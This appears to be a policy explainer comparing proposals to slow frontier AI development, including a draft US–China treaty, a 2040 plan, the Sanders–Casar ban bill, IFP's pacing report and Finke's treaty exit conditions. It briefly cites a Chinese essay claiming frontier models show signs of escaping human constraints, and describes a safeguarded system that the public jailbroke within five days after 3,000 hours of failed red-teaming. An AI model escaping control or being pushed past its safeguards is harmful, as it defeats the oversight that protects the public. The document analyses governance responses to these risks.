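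The paper also addresses the overhang, the sudden jump in AI capabilities that could follow a pause. If the deal collapsed, both countries would destroy the data centers built since it began, so that neither could restart the race with far more chips. This would be very hard to enforce, because each country would want its new chips most just when the deal collapsed.

Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. If that catastrophe killed everyone, and the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2040, each person's annual risk of death would be roughly 100 times the British limit for the public. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative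 is worse.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national law instead. Their bill, unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls for a new federal agency to enforce both. Individuals who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The bill would also commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

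The permanent ban would cover more than what is usually called superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual definition of AGI, which some academics think existing models already meet. Companies and the agency could therefore end up in court over products people use today.

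The pause has a much weaker condition for ending. It would last until the agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, and nobody would have to show that alignment had improved. An administration that opposed the pause could end it quickly by writing lax rules, while one that never staffed the agency could extend it for years. Developers would still need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

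| Proposal | Whom it binds | What stops | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | The US, China and every country that joins; others face sanctions or force | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research toward superintelligence | The US and China together; either can refuse |
| 2040 plan | The US and China, later other countries with major AI programs or chip suppliers | AI above a shared ceiling | The US and China, which raise the ceiling together |
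| Sanders–Casar bill | People and companies under US law | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI development temporarily | The new agency ends the pause; only Congress could repeal the ban |

Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the US alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo is more optimistic about the US acting first. He now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects Chinese progress to slow down too, because it depends heavily on American progress.

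Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which made strong AI legislation much more likely, according to "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026). President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, so at least some staff want more than the pacing tools their colleagues requested in July.

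### What pacing would need in practice

*How should the US prepare for increasingly automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report by the think tank IFP, examines that request. IFP calls the term "pacing" vague because it could cover many policies. It proposes a narrower meaning, in which officials and companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that work to safety research, defenses or products for customers.

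Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A researcher who signed the July statement hoping for slower progress than in 2026 might therefore never get it under IFP's version of pacing.

Any version needs a way to measure how far companies have automated their research. IFP suggests tracking:

- which research tasks companies give to AI, and how often people review the work;
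- how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones;
- how fast those models improve, and how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms, more data or more computing.

Most of this information stays inside the companies. IFP found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. It wants Congress to require incident reports and descriptions of how companies manage the risks of automated research, but would let companies choose whether to publish the measurements. That is a serious weakness, because a company close to a threshold would have the strongest reason to stop publishing. Requiring confidential reports to the government would protect trade secrets without letting companies choose whether to report.

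Agreeing on a trigger is even harder. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, so the same company could be above or below a threshold of 2. A rule would have to name the method in advance and specify what happens when results differ. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to draft the thresholds, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

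A limit on how companies use their chips might be easier to check. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. A company that had used half for research would have to cut its research computing by 60%. It could partly make up for this by running more efficient experiments. It could also disguise some research as customer use, so auditors would need to see what the chips were running.

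IFP also wants the government to build verification equipment now, including a data center designed so that outsiders can check everything it does. American courts can enforce a domestic rule without this equipment, but an agreement with China would probably require it.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

The US government has not accepted the case for slowing down. Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, citing competition with China. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. The US and Chinese governments have an official dialogue on AI, and IFP would like them to use it to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification.

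In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (ifeng, November 2026). Concern about loss of control has reached official publications, but an essay doesn't bind the government, and domestic standards are not an offer to limit development jointly with other countries.

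Being behind in the AI race could give China a reason to negotiate. "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The comparison covers two sites, not the countries' totals. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie benefits the country that is behind. By the same logic, the US would give up a lead, so it has less reason to agree unless its leaders fear losing control of AI more than they fear China.

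The gap between the countries' models is much smaller than the gap between those data centers. The best American models are about seven months ahead, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). One explanation is that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several ("China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals", November 2026). If the official is right, an American slowdown would also slow China, as Kokotajlo expects, but if the other two are right, the US would lose its lead sooner if it paused alone.

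IFP recommends tighter controls on chip exports to extend the American lead and gain time. This could help if the US used the time to prepare an agreement. But the controls might also convince Chinese leaders that any joint limit was meant to keep China behind, and they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips", December 2026). As China gains more chip factories, a treaty can rely less on monitoring TSMC.

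### How a limit would end

Finke's July 2026 paper is about how a pause would end, which most proposals leave vague. He examined how countries can leave earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None includes a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early. The US left a treaty on missile defenses in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

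Finke assumes that countries limit training and raise the limit in steps, and he uses four criteria to rate possible conditions for raising it. One criterion is accuracy, which means that meeting the condition shows the danger has fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom left to each country | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
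| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending the limit on a fixed date would be simple, but companies could spend the whole period preparing to race as soon as it ended. The limit could instead end after a period without incidents, which is easy to check, but someone who wanted it to stay could cause incidents deliberately. Safe behavior by limited models would also be weak evidence about stronger ones.

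Finke rates progress on safety as the most accurate exit condition and one of the hardest to define. He describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours, in which no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had accepted the first test as its exit condition, countries would have lifted the limit too early.

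Scher and colleagues suggest broader conditions for lifting the limit in their own treaty, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These are sensible goals, but a country that wanted to keep the limit could always argue that the consensus wasn't broad enough.

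Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. The limit would start immediately and last five years. During that time, a new international organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If countries couldn't agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data center to date, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

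The rule for deadlocks may matter more than the conditions themselves. If the US and China each independently had a 70% chance of accepting a proposed test, both would accept it 49% of the time. Without agreement, the limits would stay in place under the draft treaty, because either country can block a change. Under Finke's plan, they would expire unless both countries agreed to extend them. A government that expects AI to be very dangerous should prefer the treaty's rule, while one that mainly fears losing AI's benefits should prefer Finke's.

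To leave the draft treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage a sudden exit, but they might also discourage countries from joining. Kokotajlo's plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, although Astral Codex Ten expresses doubt that an agreement that achieved nothing would last fifty years.

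Even if nobody formally lifted a fixed limit on computing, better algorithms would loosen it every year unless the ban on research worked.
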